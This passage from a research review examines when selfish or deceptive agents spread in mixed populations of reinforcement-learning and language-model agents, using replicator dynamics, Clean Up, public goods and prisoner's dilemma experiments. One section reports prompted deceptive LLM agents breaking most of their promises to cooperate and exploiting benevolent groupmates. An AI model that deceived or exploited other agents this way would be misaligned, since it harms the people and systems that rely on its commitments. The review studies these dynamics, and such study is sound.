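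The gain from selfishness is therefore positive at one end of the diagram and negative at the other. In a large population with randomly formed groups, the first selfish agents would spread but not take over completely, so the population would settle into a mixture of selfish and prosocial agents. The boat example also had a stable mixture, but here even a single prosocial agent does better by cleaning.

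If the five agents are the whole population, selection may still remove a lone cleaner, because it can earn less than the defectors who eat the apples that grow thanks to its cleaning. In one trial with a team of GPT-6-Luna agents that had no assigned roles, one agent ate 39 apples and never cleaned, while another cleared 49 cells of waste and ate none.

Claude kept cleaning when it played the river game with four other models, and its share of the work grew over the five trials. The team collected more apples than any team of identical models except the all-Claude one. But Claude earned far less than it did with copies of itself, and the models that cleaned least gained most from the mixed team. One cooperative agent thus made a large difference to the group total in the river game, though it had almost no effect in the orchard.

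In the version of Clean Up that Willis and colleagues used, pollution falls only if at least two agents clean at the same time. This rule creates a welfare tipping point. The group's total return jumps when the number of prosocial agents rises from one to two, so in a group of seven it drops sharply when the number of selfish agents rises from five to six.

The selfish agents in this experiment also cleaned the river, but waited until it was dirtier. A model in which selfish agents never clean would therefore overestimate the damage each one does.

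In a third game from Willis and colleagues, training agents on their own reward did not always produce the more profitable policy. Agents ate mushrooms that benefited either themselves or the whole group, and each kind grew back faster when agents ate more of it. Policies that favoured the shared mushrooms generally earned more, even for the agent using them. Selfish learners that started from scratch in a full group did not find these policies, because the benefits arrived too late for them to connect with their earlier choices. They did find them if they started alone and the group grew gradually. In such a game, the selfish curve can lie below the prosocial one simply because selfish agents learned badly.

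### Envy and guilt

Hughes and colleagues asked how many prosocial agents it takes to rescue a group of selfish learners. They gave some agents Fehr and Schmidt's utility function, adapted so that agents compared recent rewards during play. Some of these agents disliked earning less than other group members, and some disliked earning more. Hughes and colleagues likened the first dislike to envy and the second to guilt. Each group had five agents, any of which could fine another. A fine took 50 from the target's reward and 1 from the reward of the agent that imposed it, while an apple was worth 1.

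In the harvesting game, one envious agent was enough to make over-harvesting unprofitable for the other four, even if none of them cared about fairness. The envious agent fines agents that get ahead of it by over-harvesting. The fine comes soon after the offence, which helps selfish learners connect the two. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the envious agent's own signal, the benefit disappeared.

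Guilt changes only the behaviour of the agent that feels it, and selfish groupmates can exploit that agent. It also weakens when it is most needed, because an agent that is behind everyone else feels no guilt. In a simplified argument for large groups, Hughes and colleagues assume that a defector earns more than a cooperator in the short run. A guilty agent then prefers to cooperate only if cooperators make up more than $1/\beta$ of the group, where $\beta$ is the weight it places on guilt about being ahead. With a weight of 2, for example, more than half the group must be cooperating.

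In Clean Up, groups succeeded only when all five agents felt guilt. In those groups, two agents did most of the cleaning and the total return was high. Envy did not help, because fining agents for being ahead doesn't make cleaning more attractive. A guilty agent can reduce its lead by cleaning, which creates apples for others. In the harvesting game, guilt helped only a little, because the guilt signal changed too quickly with the positions of the apples for agents to learn restraint from it.

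The critical number of selfish agents depends on whether prosocial agents can change what selfish agents earn. In Clean Up, even one selfish agent was too many for guilty agents, while in the harvesting game one envious agent could restrain four selfish ones. However, fines cancel much of what the group gains from better harvesting. Hughes and colleagues measured the group's outcomes, but not whether the envious agent earned more than its selfish groupmates. An agent that gives up reward to fine others, while the whole group shares the benefit, could still be selected against.

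Willis and colleagues measure how prosocial each agent must be using the self-interest level, the largest share of its own reward that every agent can keep while the group still learns to cooperate fully. Under reward exchange, the share each agent keeps is $k$. They started with seven selfish learners and lowered $k$ for all of them in steps until the group's total reward was statistically as good as the best they had measured. The level was between 0.29 and 0.33 in the harvesting game and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Clean Up. At $k=0.29$, an agent still values its own apple about two and a half times as much as an apple eaten by any one groupmate. Because all seven agents changed together, the result does not show how many of them could have remained selfish.

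### Populations with many types

*Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) studies mixed populations in which every agent keeps learning. It uses one selfish type of agent, four prosocial types and four antisocial types. Each of the nine populations had 16 agents. A different type formed the majority in each population, with eight agents, and the other eight types had one agent each. In every episode, each agent chose a partner after seeing everyone's last move, and the pair played a prisoner's dilemma. Both agents got 3 if they cooperated and 1 if they defected. If only one defected, it got 4 and the other got 0.

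The prosocial types differed in what they valued:

| Majority type | What it values | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | The pair's total return | About 70% cooperation |
| Kind | Cooperating with anyone | About 70% cooperation |
| Norm-following | Not defecting on an agent that last cooperated | About 60% cooperation, with much exploitation |
| Equality-minded | Equal returns | Less cooperation, but selfish learners cooperated most |

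Averaged over 20 runs of 30,000 episodes, selfish and antisocial agents generally received higher returns than prosocial ones, both with one selfish agent among 16 and with eight. These results therefore don't suggest that a prosocial majority could resist the first selfish agent. Collective return broadly followed the level of cooperation. But the experiment included only these two selfish shares, and each population also contained antisocial agents, so it cannot show whether returns fall gradually or abruptly as the selfish share rises.

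Partner choice did not help prosocial agents as it does in the theory. The norm-following agents learned to choose partners that defected, because with such partners they could never break their rule against defecting on a cooperator. These agents cooperated nearly all the time and earned the least of any type. Partner choice protects prosocial agents only if their values make them prefer cooperative partners.

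The selfish learners mostly defected, but how often they cooperated depended on the majority. They cooperated only about 10% of the time among utilitarian agents late in training, but nearly 40% of the time among equality-minded agents. This partly supports the idea that equality-minded agents can teach selfish ones to cooperate, although the equality-minded agents did not learn to cooperate fully themselves. Mutual defection is just as equal as mutual cooperation, which is why McAvoy and colleagues' learners also needed to value the total payoff.

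### The advantage of being the only free-rider

*Learning to Contest* (Savcı, 2026) studies a game in which the first free-rider has the most to gain. In each of 100 steps, one unit of a resource is available, and each of six agents either claims it or yields. A lone claimer gets all of it, and if nobody claims, it goes to the agent that has received least so far. If several agents claim, they waste a fraction $c$ of it and split the rest equally.

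If prosocial agents always yield, selfish agents always claim and half of each contested unit goes to waste, the returns are:

| Selfish agents | Each prosocial agent earns | Each selfish agent earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.7 | – | 100 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 0 | 25 | 50 |
| 3 | 0 | 16.7 | 50 |
| 6 | – | 8.3 | 50 |

The first selfish agent takes everything but leaves the total unchanged. The second halves the total, because the two agents compete for each unit. Savcı found that agents learned to yield when trained to maximise a measure of group welfare that gives most weight to the worst-off, and that a lone free-rider then took the entire resource.

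Savcı then trained fair agents against free-riders, alternating between training the fair team and training a new free-rider to exploit it, while keeping the earlier free-riders as opponents. The fair agents can see how often each agent has claimed and how much it has collected. When a fair agent contests a free-rider's claim, both get $(1-c)/2$. If it doesn't, the free-rider gets 1 and the fair agent gets nothing. The fair agents learned to take turns when nobody was free-riding and to contest claims when somebody was.

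To test the fair team, Savcı froze its policy and trained new free-riders against it. The table shows the free-riders' earnings as a multiple of an equal share of the resource the group collected, after the fair team had trained with up to four free-riders.

| Waste when contested | One free-rider | Two free-riders | Three free-riders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.22 | 1.11 | 1.07 |
| 50% | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
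| 70% | 1.51 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 1.60 | 1.05 | 1.00 |

A lone free-rider earned 13% to 60% more than an equal share, while larger groups of free-riders earned at most 11% more. Savcı attributes this drop to the smaller surplus available when there are fewer cooperators. The pattern is the reverse of bistability, in which the returns to selfishness rise as it spreads.

As a rough estimate from these figures, if the group's total did not change, the first agent to switch from fair to selfish would gain between 13% and 60% of an equal share, the second between 3% and 17%, and the third at most 13%. Selection would therefore favour the first free-riders strongly and later ones much less. In related experiments with up to two free-riders, the fair teams still collected 83% to 96% of the resource, so the damage to the total was modest.

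The training did not fully protect the team from free-riders. The trained free-riders learned to avoid retaliation by waiting until the last quarter of the game before claiming often. A free-rider that always claimed was not deterred either. Even against fair agents trained the same way, it earned 1.28 times an equal share at 30% waste and 3.93 times at 90%.

A lone free-rider also did better in larger teams. When Savcı used the policy trained with six agents in a team of 24, one free-rider earned up to 8.8 times an equal share, because the others were slow to detect it among so many agents. The policy worked well in larger teams when free-riders were kept at one sixth of the team. At 90% waste, their advantage fell from 2.5 times an equal share in teams of six to 1.5 times in teams of 48. Plotting returns only against the selfish share would therefore obscure the effect of team size, since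 a single free-rider is a smaller share of a larger team but harder to detect.

### Types that go on learning

The main weakness of this evidence is that the types in most of these diagrams cannot adapt as they would in a real population. Hughes and colleagues created some types by restricting what agents could do, and Willis and colleagues froze their agents' policies before mixing the types. A frozen prosocial agent keeps cleaning for groupmates that have stopped, while a frozen selfish agent cannot learn to clean when nobody else does. Freezing may therefore exaggerate both the selfish agents' advantage when they are rare and the damage they do when they are common.

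Agents given their roles by prompt have more room to adapt. In *OpenSocialJax*, an agent with the selfish prompt is told to care only about its own score, but it can still clean. Even so, an agent instructed to be selfish may behave differently from one trained on its own reward.

Perolat and colleagues' diagrams changed substantially as agents kept learning. After 500 training episodes, each agent that switched to not using the beam lowered everyone else's returns. After 3,000 episodes, once more than five agents were not using the beam, another such switch helped those that still did. Group returns also changed drastically during training without any change in what the agents valued. After about 900 episodes, agents became so good at harvesting that they began to strip the orchard, and at the lowest point they collected less than half as many apples as when they had acted at random. Returns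 recovered once agents learned to use the beam on each other. A diagram made from policies frozen during the collapse could therefore make it look permanent.

Continued learning can change whether purely selfish agents cooperate. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) compares selfish agents that adjust their strategies gradually with agents that choose from a fixed set of strategies by copying successful neighbours. The gradual learners can reach cooperation where copying fails, provided some of them learn faster than others.

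*Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas* (2026) separates some of these effects by letting only cooperators or only defectors learn, and by testing policies frozen after anywhere from 50 to 800 training episodes. A fuller test would let both types learn in every mixture:

1. Train one set of agents in an all-prosocial group and another in an all-selfish group.
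2. For each number of selfish agents, assign the objectives and let everyone continue learning until returns settle. Do this once from each set of starting policies.
3. Record the material return of each type throughout, and repeat with several random seeds.
4. Compare the resulting curves with those from frozen policies.

Training a group of seven in eight mixtures, from two starting points with five seeds each, would take 80 runs, or about 1.4 billion steps at the 18 million that Willis and colleagues used for each stage of training. If both starting points gave the same curves, those curves could be put directly into the replicator equation. Otherwise, each type's return would depend on the population's history as well as its current mix, and a single curve would not be enough to predict whether selfish agents spread.

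## Whether a selfish agent can be answered individually

Selfish agents may lose their advantage if cooperators can withhold help from them alone. This is easier in a pair than in a group that shares a river, where a cooperator that stops cleaning also hurts the other cleaners.

### Reciprocity in larger groups

Reciprocators cooperate with those who cooperate. Pinheiro, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2014) point out in *Evolution of All-or-None Strategies in Repeated Public Goods Dilemmas* that in a group it is hard to identify whom to reciprocate. An agent that notices a shortfall in cooperation can often react only to the group as a whole.

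In a simple model, groups of $n$ form at random and play $T$ rounds of the linear public goods game, with contributions of 1 and a multiplier $r$. Selfish agents never contribute. Reciprocators contribute in the first round and continue only while everyone does, so a single selfish member ends cooperation after one round.

Compared with a selfish agent among the same groupmates, a reciprocator always loses $1-r/n$ in the first round. If all its groupmates are reciprocators, it also gains $r-1$ in each of the remaining $T-1$ rounds. At a selfish share $s$, the chance of having only reciprocators as groupmates is $(1-s)^{n-1}$, so the two types earn the same when

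$$(1-s^*)^{n-1}\,(T-1)(r-1) = 1-\frac{r}{n}.$$

For games of 20 rounds, the invasion thresholds are:

| Group size | Multiplier 1.5 | Multiplier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97% | no dilemma |
| 4 | 60% | 70% |
| 16 | 14% | 19% |
| 64 | 4% | 5% |

With a multiplier of 1.5, reciprocators can displace selfish agents when agents interact in pairs if they start with a 3% share. They need a starting share of 40% in groups of four and 96% in groups of 64. Boyd and Richerson made the general argument in 1988 in *The Evolution of Reciprocity in Sizable Groups*. According to Takezawa's *Revisiting 'The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups'*, they concluded that reciprocity cannot explain cooperation in repeated group dilemmas.

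More tolerant reciprocators continue as long as three members of a group of four contribute. With a multiplier of 2, this tolerance raises the invasion threshold from 70% to 85% selfish. But it also lets rare selfish agents invade, because three reciprocators will keep contributing alongside a free-rider for all 20 rounds. The selfish agents settle at about 28% of the population.

Graded responses may help more. Takezawa replaced the all-or-nothing rule with one in which agents continuously adjust their contributions to the others' average. Reciprocators could then take over when starting from a much wider range of population shares, even in randomly formed groups of more than 100.

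Groups may also not form at random. Schonmann and Boyd (2016), in *A simple rule for the evolution of contingent cooperation in large groups*, study populations in which members of a group tend to be related. Rare reciprocators then meet each other more often than they would by chance. Modest relatedness is enough for them to spread if they need only a small fraction of the group to cooperate, but relatedness must be high if they need nearly everyone to cooperate. Schonmann and Boyd argue that earlier models underestimated this effect by ignoring that finding one relative in a group makes it more likely that other members are relatives too.

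None of these rules singles out the free-rider. Pinheiro and colleagues searched all the strategies that respond to the number of contributors in the previous round, in groups of up to ten. The most successful one cooperates only after a round in which everyone contributed or everyone defected. This lets a group recover quickly from a mistake. But the strategy still needs a critical starting share to spread against agents that always defect.

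### Strategies for pairs

In a two-player game, an agent can retaliate against a defector without hurting anyone else. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, had ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner gets nothing. They prompted each model for 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies. ChatGPT-4o then turned all the strategy descriptions into programs, which played matches of 1,000 rounds.

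ChatGPT-4o's cooperative strategies always cooperated with each other but did so only 37% of the time against aggressive ones. Most neutral and cooperative strategies resembled tit-for-tat. With the default prompt and no noise, the average returns per round were:

| | ChatGPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Two cooperative strategies | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| Aggressive with cooperative partner | 2.09 | 1.42 |
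| Cooperative with aggressive partner | 1.55 | 1.41 |
| Two aggressive strategies | 1.81 | 1.56 |
| Invasion threshold (aggressive share) | 78% | 91% |

The thresholds in the last row follow from the formula for two types. ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies earned more than their cooperative partners, 2.09 against 1.55, but less than the 3.00 that cooperative strategies earned with each other. An aggressive newcomer therefore cannot invade a cooperative population.

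Willis and colleagues also simulated selection with a Moran process among 12 agents, running it 100 times for each setting. In one version, eight agents started out aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral. If payoffs had no effect on selection, the population would end up all-aggressive in 67% of runs. The actual figures were 66% with ChatGPT-4o's strategies and 36% with Claude's.

ChatGPT-4o's high result is compatible with a starting share of two thirds, below the 78% threshold, because the population has only 12 agents and no agent plays itself. With eight aggressive agents, all three types have almost exactly the same expected return, 1.94 per round, so chance decided the outcome. For Claude, the expected returns at the same point were 1.51 for aggressive agents, 1.84 for cooperative agents and 1.88 for neutral ones. When the population started with equal numbers of all three types,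 it became all-aggressive in 14% of runs for ChatGPT-4o and 4% for Claude.

The thresholds depend on the prompt's wording. They disappear when the models criticise and revise their own strategies, or when the prompt describes the game as a real-world situation such as a trade negotiation. Cooperative strategies then earn more whatever the mix of cooperative and aggressive strategies. Revision also made ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies more cooperative, which raised their payoff against cooperative partners from 2.09 to 2.57, so they lost less ground to the cooperators. When two-thirds of the starting population was aggressive, 49% of runs with these revised strategies still ended all-aggressive.

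These results probably understate how well a capable selfish agent would do, because Claude's aggressive strategies earned less than half of what they could have earned by cooperating. A selfish learner that discovered tit-for-tat would look like a cooperator in this game, so selection would not act against it.

### When defection could be a mistake

An agent can answer a defector fairly only if it can tell deliberate defection from error. Willis and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 10% chance that each action would flip. They write that in a noiseless game, a partner that breaks a run of cooperation is surely trying to exploit you, but with noise it may have defected by mistake. They suggest that this uncertainty helps restrained aggression go unpunished.

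Cooperators lost heavily. Two of Claude's cooperative strategies earned 2.07 per round with the default prompt, down from 2.99. From a balanced start, the share of runs that ended all-aggressive rose from 4% to 15% for Claude, but only from 14% to 16% for ChatGPT-4o.

The default thresholds disappear with noise, because cooperative strategies then earn more than aggressive ones whether their partner is cooperative or aggressive. Noise can still increase the number of aggressive outcomes, since it narrows the gap in earnings between the strategies and leaves more to chance. Of the runs that started two-thirds aggressive, 59% of ChatGPT-4o's and 41% of Claude's ended all-aggressive, both below the 67% expected by chance.

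Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Not a Monolith*, repeated the experiment with models from four Chinese companies and found that noise had a stronger effect. One model, GPT-5.4 Mini, converted all the strategies into programs, so differences in coding ability did not affect the comparison. Each setting was run 500 times. The table gives the results for the default prompt, again with eight aggressive agents among the 12 at the start.

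| Model | Threshold without noise | Runs ending all-aggressive | The same with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | none: cooperators always ahead | 37% | 75% |
| Qwen3-Max | nearly 100% aggressive | 19% | 77% |
| Kimi K2.5 | none: cooperators always ahead | 17% | 59% |
| GLM-5.1 | none: cooperators always ahead | 45% | 72% |

Individual punishment is clearest among Qwen's strategies. The aggressive ones never cooperated, and the cooperative ones almost never cooperated with them. Aggressive strategies earned about 1.00 against any partner, while cooperative strategies earned 3.00 with each other.

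In the runs without noise, one exception was GLM with the real-world description of the game. Its payoffs imply a threshold of about 71%, and 70% of runs ended all-aggressive. As with ChatGPT-4o, the starting mix was close to the point where the returns cross in a population of 12.

With noise, the share of all-aggressive outcomes exceeded the 67% expected from chance in three of the four models. The standard error is about two percentage points, so selection probably favoured aggression in these runs. Even from a balanced start, noise raised that share from 1–9% to 28–44%. Individual punishment therefore protects cooperators well when actions are reliable, but much less well when one action in ten is an accident.

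### The same model in pairs and in a group

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, tested agents in both settings. Every agent ran on the language model Gemma-3-12B and had one of three personas. Neutral agents maximised their own payoff, so they come closest to selfish learners. Deceptive agents also put their own payoff first and were invited in their prompt to mislead others. Benevolent agents cared about their partner's payoff as much as their own but would defend themselves against exploitation.

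Pairs of agents played 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with a 10% chance that an action would flip. In some games, the agents could send each other one message per round. Messages helped honest agents explain a defection and resume cooperation. After a round of mutual defection, neutral agents returned to cooperation 22% of the time with messages, compared with 9% without them. Deceptive agents broke 84% of their promises to cooperate, and their partners learned to distrust them.

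The table shows average returns per round. It matches the results that Tirapongprasert and colleagues report for games with messages.

| | Neutral partner | Deceptive partner | Benevolent partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral agent earns | 2.33 | 1.55 | 1.84 |
| Deceptive agent earns | 1.69 | 1.45 | 1.63 |
| Benevolent agent earns | 2.34 | 1.68 | 1.90 |

Benevolent agents earn the most with every type of partner, and deceptive agents earn the least. Under the replicator equation, deceptive agents therefore die out whatever the starting mix, and benevolent agents eventually take over.

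Benevolent agents' advantage over neutral ones is less secure. A rare benevolent agent leads neutral ones by only 0.01, based on just 15 games per pairing. When Tirapongprasert and colleagues resampled the games 2,000 times, an all-benevolent population was stable in 70% of samples. If benevolent agents replaced neutral ones, the group's average return would fall from 2.33 to 1.90. Without messages, the most common stable outcome was an all-neutral population, and deceptive agents could persist in 26% of samples.

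The group game gave nearly the opposite result. In each round, each of four agents chose either to harvest apples or to clean a river. Eight units of waste arrived per round and each cleaner removed four, so the group needed about two cleaners to keep the apples growing. Only harvesters received apples. The table shows returns per round when one newcomer joined three agents of another type.

| Newcomer and hosts | Newcomer, with messages | Each host, with messages | Newcomer, silent | Each host, silent |
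|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive among benevolent | 7.13 | 1.38 | 3.76 | 2.14 |
| Deceptive among neutral | 7.87 | 1.21 | 3.92 | 2.03 |
| Neutral among benevolent | 1.50 | 2.39 | 4.03 | 1.72 |
| Benevolent among deceptive | 0.79 | 3.32 | 1.86 | 2.64 |

A lone deceptive agent earned 5.75 more than each of its benevolent hosts when agents could exchange messages, and 1.62 more when they could not. It often promised to clean and then harvested, and its hosts cleaned more than they did in games without messages. A neutral newcomer earned more than its benevolent hosts without messages but less when everyone could talk, so communication protected the group against an agent that was self-interested but not deceptive.

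The agents could see which member was harvesting, because the prompt listed each agent's past actions by name. They still failed to stop the deceptive agent, because they could not keep it from the apples. If they stopped cleaning, they would lose their own harvest too.

To spread in a large population, a lone deceptive agent has to earn more than benevolent agents do in groups of their own, and it almost certainly does here. The largest total in any of these mixed groups was 11.50, and an equal share of that is 2.9, far below the deceptive agent's 7.13. It is less clear whether benevolent agents could invade a deceptive population, because a lone benevolent agent's return of 0.79 would have to be compared with the return in an all-deceptive group.

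The deceptive agent also did not reduce the group's total. A group of one deceiver and three benevolent agents collected 11.27 apples per round with messages, compared with 8.67 when the newcomer was neutral, because groups without a deceiver often cleaned more than needed. The deceiver took most of the apples, so selection would favour it even though the total was high. A population with many deceivers would have fewer agents to do the cleaning.

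### Groups in which agents see only a total

In very large groups, agents may not know who is free-riding. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied this case with Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. For each game, each model wrote 512 strategies from prosocial instructions and 512 from selfish ones. Every game lasted 20 rounds, and after each round agents saw only how many others had cooperated.

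Three games covered different kinds of dilemma:

- In the public goods game, the group doubled all contributions and shared them equally.
- In the collective-risk game, everyone received 2 if at least half the group contributed, and each agent that did not contribute kept 1.
- In the common-pool game, agents harvested a resource gently or intensively. It recovered fully if everyone was gentle, and a single round of intensive harvesting by everyone destroyed it for good.

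Willis and colleagues first mixed one model's prosocial and selfish strategies in every proportion, in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256. They measured welfare from 0%, the lowest total the game allows, to 100%, the highest.

| Game | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Collapses at about 60% selfish | Stays good even when all are selfish | Collapses at about 60% selfish |
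| Collective risk | High up to about 60% selfish | High up to about 50% selfish | High up to about 55% selfish |
| Common pool | High in prosocial groups of every size | High at every mixture in groups of four, but at most 50% in groups of 64 | High in prosocial groups of every size |

The collapses in the public goods game fit the view that cooperation lasts until selfish agents reach a critical number. A typical prosocial strategy from GPT-5.4 Mini contributed as long as at least half the group had done so in the previous round. Claude's contributed less often as others stopped. These strategies kept contributing alongside a large selfish minority but stopped when there were more selfish agents, which left GPT's mostly selfish groups with nearly the lowest possible welfare.

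Gemini did well for a different reason. Its selfish strategies started by cooperating more often than those of the other two models, and its prosocial strategies were the least cooperative of the three. The two instructions therefore produced fairly similar behaviour, so adding selfish agents made less difference.

In the collective-risk game, welfare was highest with roughly equal numbers of prosocial and selfish agents, because contributions were wasted once half the group had contributed. Prosocial agents often gave more than the group needed, so selfish agents could easily invade a mostly prosocial group.

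### What users would copy

Welfare at each mixture does not determine which strategies people would choose, so Willis and colleagues also simulated 512 users who copied each other. Each user had an assistant with one of the three models and a prosocial or selfish instruction. In each generation, every assistant played at least four games in random groups. Each user then compared returns with another user and was more likely to copy that user's model and instruction if the other return was higher. Occasionally a user switched at random. After 2,000 generations, the averages over 100 simulations were:

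| Game | Prosocial share, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Prosocial share, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In groups of 64, selfish instructions won in all three games. Welfare in the collective-risk game was 23%, but this doesn't indicate partial success, since it would be about 24% if nobody ever contributed. That figure is above zero because the lowest total occurs when contributors just miss the target and waste their contributions. GPT's selfish strategies were the most popular in both this game (80% of users) and the public goods game (65%).

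Random switching may explain why some users in large groups remain prosocial. In each generation, 0.25% of users switched instruction at random. With the copying rule that Willis and colleagues used, this would keep about 11% of users prosocial even if selfish users' returns were higher by 4% of the possible range. The prosocial share of 9% to 19% is therefore unlikely to reflect a mixture in which both types earn the same.

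The results for groups of four look better, but the common-pool game is a special case. By the end, 84% of users had chosen Gemini, split almost evenly between prosocial and selfish instructions, and both kinds of Gemini strategy kept the resource productive in small groups. The 91% welfare therefore came mainly from the choice of model, and the 56% prosocial share is weak evidence that selection favoured prosocial instructions.

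### Why small groups did better

Willis and colleagues attribute the difference to group selection. The makeup of small groups varies more by chance, so some contain only prosocial agents and do very well. If half the population is prosocial, a randomly formed group of four has a one in 16 chance of being entirely prosocial. For a group of 64, the chance is less than one in ten billion billion.

Prosocial agents may also be in successful groups more often because each raises the prosocial share of its own group, as in LaCroix and Mohseni's model. With the population evenly split, a prosocial agent's group of four is 62.5% prosocial on average, compared with 37.5% for a selfish agent's group. In groups of 64, this 25-percentage-point difference shrinks to 1.6 points.

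Lucky draws in a few games cannot be the main cause. Willis and colleagues had each agent play 16 games per generation instead of four, which averages out more of the luck, but the results barely changed. The average difference in group composition does not depend on the number of games, so it could still explain them.

The experiment also changed the incentive to cooperate along with the number of agents. In the public goods game, the multiplier stayed at 2 for every group size, so a contribution of 1 returned 0.50 to its giver in groups of four but only 0.03 in groups of 64. Each contribution therefore lost its giver almost twice as much in the larger groups.

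Stronger copying, meaning that users responded more sharply to differences in return, did not restore cooperation either, and generally lowered the prosocial share further. Larger groups were riskier at every strength of selection that Willis and colleagues tried.

They used small models at low reasoning effort, and stronger ones might write better strategies. Each strategy could respond to the history of a game, but no agent could rewrite its strategy after seeing it fail. The agents' types also came from instructions rather than from training on different rewards. By contrast, McAvoy and colleagues' fairness-minded learners succeeded in pairs because both partners kept learning.

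### Separating group size from anonymity

The pair and group experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of individual punishment. In pairs, an agent knows who defected and can withhold cooperation from that agent alone. Gemma's agents in groups of four knew who was harvesting but could not exclude that agent. In groups of 64, agents did not know who was free-riding and could not respond to free-riders individually.

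Group size itself seems to affect cooperation, at least among people. In *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) varied the number of players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma while holding the main payoffs constant. Cooperation still fell as groups grew, which they attribute to greater uncertainty about what the others would do.

People can sustain cooperation even in large groups if they can respond to individuals. In *Think global, act local* (Hauser, Hendriks et al., 2016), groups of about 39 people played a public goods game for 20 rounds. After each round, every player played a prisoner's dilemma with the same two neighbours. Contributions to the group held steady when players knew what these neighbours had contributed, and declined when they did not. Informed players withheld cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma from neighbours who had contributed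 less than they had.

Hauser and colleagues found the same pattern in a group of 1,000, where each player had only one partner. This time, players in both conditions learned what one other person had contributed, but that person was their partner in only one condition. Players had the same amount of information in both conditions, so the difference came from being able to act on it.

A similar test with artificial agents could combine groups of 4 and 64 with three conditions:

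1. Agents see only the number of contributors.
2. Agents see what each member contributed, but can respond only by changing their own contribution to the group.
3. Agents see what a few members contributed, and can withhold help from those members in a separate pair game.

A contribution should return the same amount to its giver in both group sizes, so that larger groups do not also have weaker incentives. Agents in the first two conditions should also play the pair game, without knowing what their partners contributed. The models would need to write new strategies for each condition, because a strategy written for an anonymous group has no rule for responding to individuals.

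If cooperation recovered in the second condition, anonymity would have been the obstacle. If it recovered only in the third, the inability to exclude would have been the obstacle. If large groups still did worse than small ones in the third condition, size would matter for some other reason.

The stakes of the pair game would have to be set carefully. In Hauser and colleagues' groups of 39, a player who withheld the full contribution of 20 units saved about 19, after subtracting the share that would have come back. The player lost 18 units if one neighbour stopped cooperating and 36 if both did. Low contributors raised their contributions only when both neighbours had withheld cooperation. In the group of 1,000, each player had only one partner, so free-riding would have earned slightly more even if that partner always retaliated. People kept contributing anyway, but a population that copies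 whichever strategy earns most might not.

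## Whether selfishness spreads by replacement or by learning

In a Moran process, selfishness spreads when a copy of a selfish agent replaces a prosocial agent. The simulated users who copied one another's assistants changed their population in much the same way. But an agent can also remain in the population, keep its type, and learn to defect because defecting brought rewards or because it saw others do it. The number of selfish agents can then stay constant while selfish conduct, the share of actions that are defections, keeps growing.

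When prosocial agents learn to defect, it takes fewer selfish agents to end cooperation. Suppose that selfish agents always defect and that cooperating is worthwhile only while fewer than 40% of actions are defections. If prosocial agents never defect, cooperation lasts until 40% of the population is selfish. If they have learned to defect a quarter of the time, it lasts only until 20% is selfish, because $0.2+0.8\times0.25=0.4$. Once they defect 40% of the time, cooperation ends even if no agents are selfish.

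### Earning more than others, or more than before

Selection favours agents that earn more than other agents. An agent that learns from its own rewards favours whichever of its own actions earn it more. In a large population with random partners, selection and learning usually favour the same behaviour, but in a small group they can favour different behaviours.

In the earlier example, ten agents share a river that needs four cleaners. The four cleaners get 6 apples each and the other six agents get 8. If a cleaner copies the top earners, the river clogs. A cleaner that learns from its own rewards would find that stopping cuts its return from 6 to 2, so it would go back to cleaning. Four agents could therefore keep cleaning even if all ten were selfish learners, although they might not find this arrangement. In the donation game, by contrast, whatever the others do, an agent saves $c$ by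 refusing to give, so selection and learning both lead to universal defection.

### One learner as a population of actions

The mathematics of learning and selection is closely related. A simple policy-gradient learner keeps a score $\theta_i$ for each action and chooses action $i$ with probability $p_i = e^{\theta_i}/\sum_j e^{\theta_j}$. After each encounter, it adjusts the scores in whatever direction raises its expected return $v$. Raising $\theta_i$ slightly increases $p_i$ in proportion to $p_i(1-p_i)$ and reduces every other $p_j$ in proportion to $p_ip_j$. If action $i$ earns $Q_i$ against the current partner, the effect on the expected return is

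$$\frac{\partial v}{\partial \theta_i} = p_i\,(Q_i - v).$$

Bouteiller and colleagues point out that this has the same form as the replicator equation, with actions in place of types. One learner can therefore be treated as a population of actions, in which those that earn more than the learner's average become more common.

The likeness is incomplete because the formula gives the change in the scores, while the replicator equation gives the change in the shares themselves. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) makes the same distinction. With two actions, if $p$ is the probability of defecting and $g$ is the constant gain from it, the learner follows

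$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2p^2(1-p)^2 g ,$$

whereas the replicator equation gives $p(1-p)g$. The difference is largest when defection is rare. With $g=1$, the times are:

| Increase in defection | Replicator equation | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million to 1% | 9.2 | about 500,000 |
| 1% to 99% | 9.2 | 108 |

The policy-gradient times also depend on the learning rate, so the useful comparison is between the two rows. A learner that almost never tries defecting takes an extremely long time to discover that it brings a higher reward. Seeing another agent defect could remove this delay.

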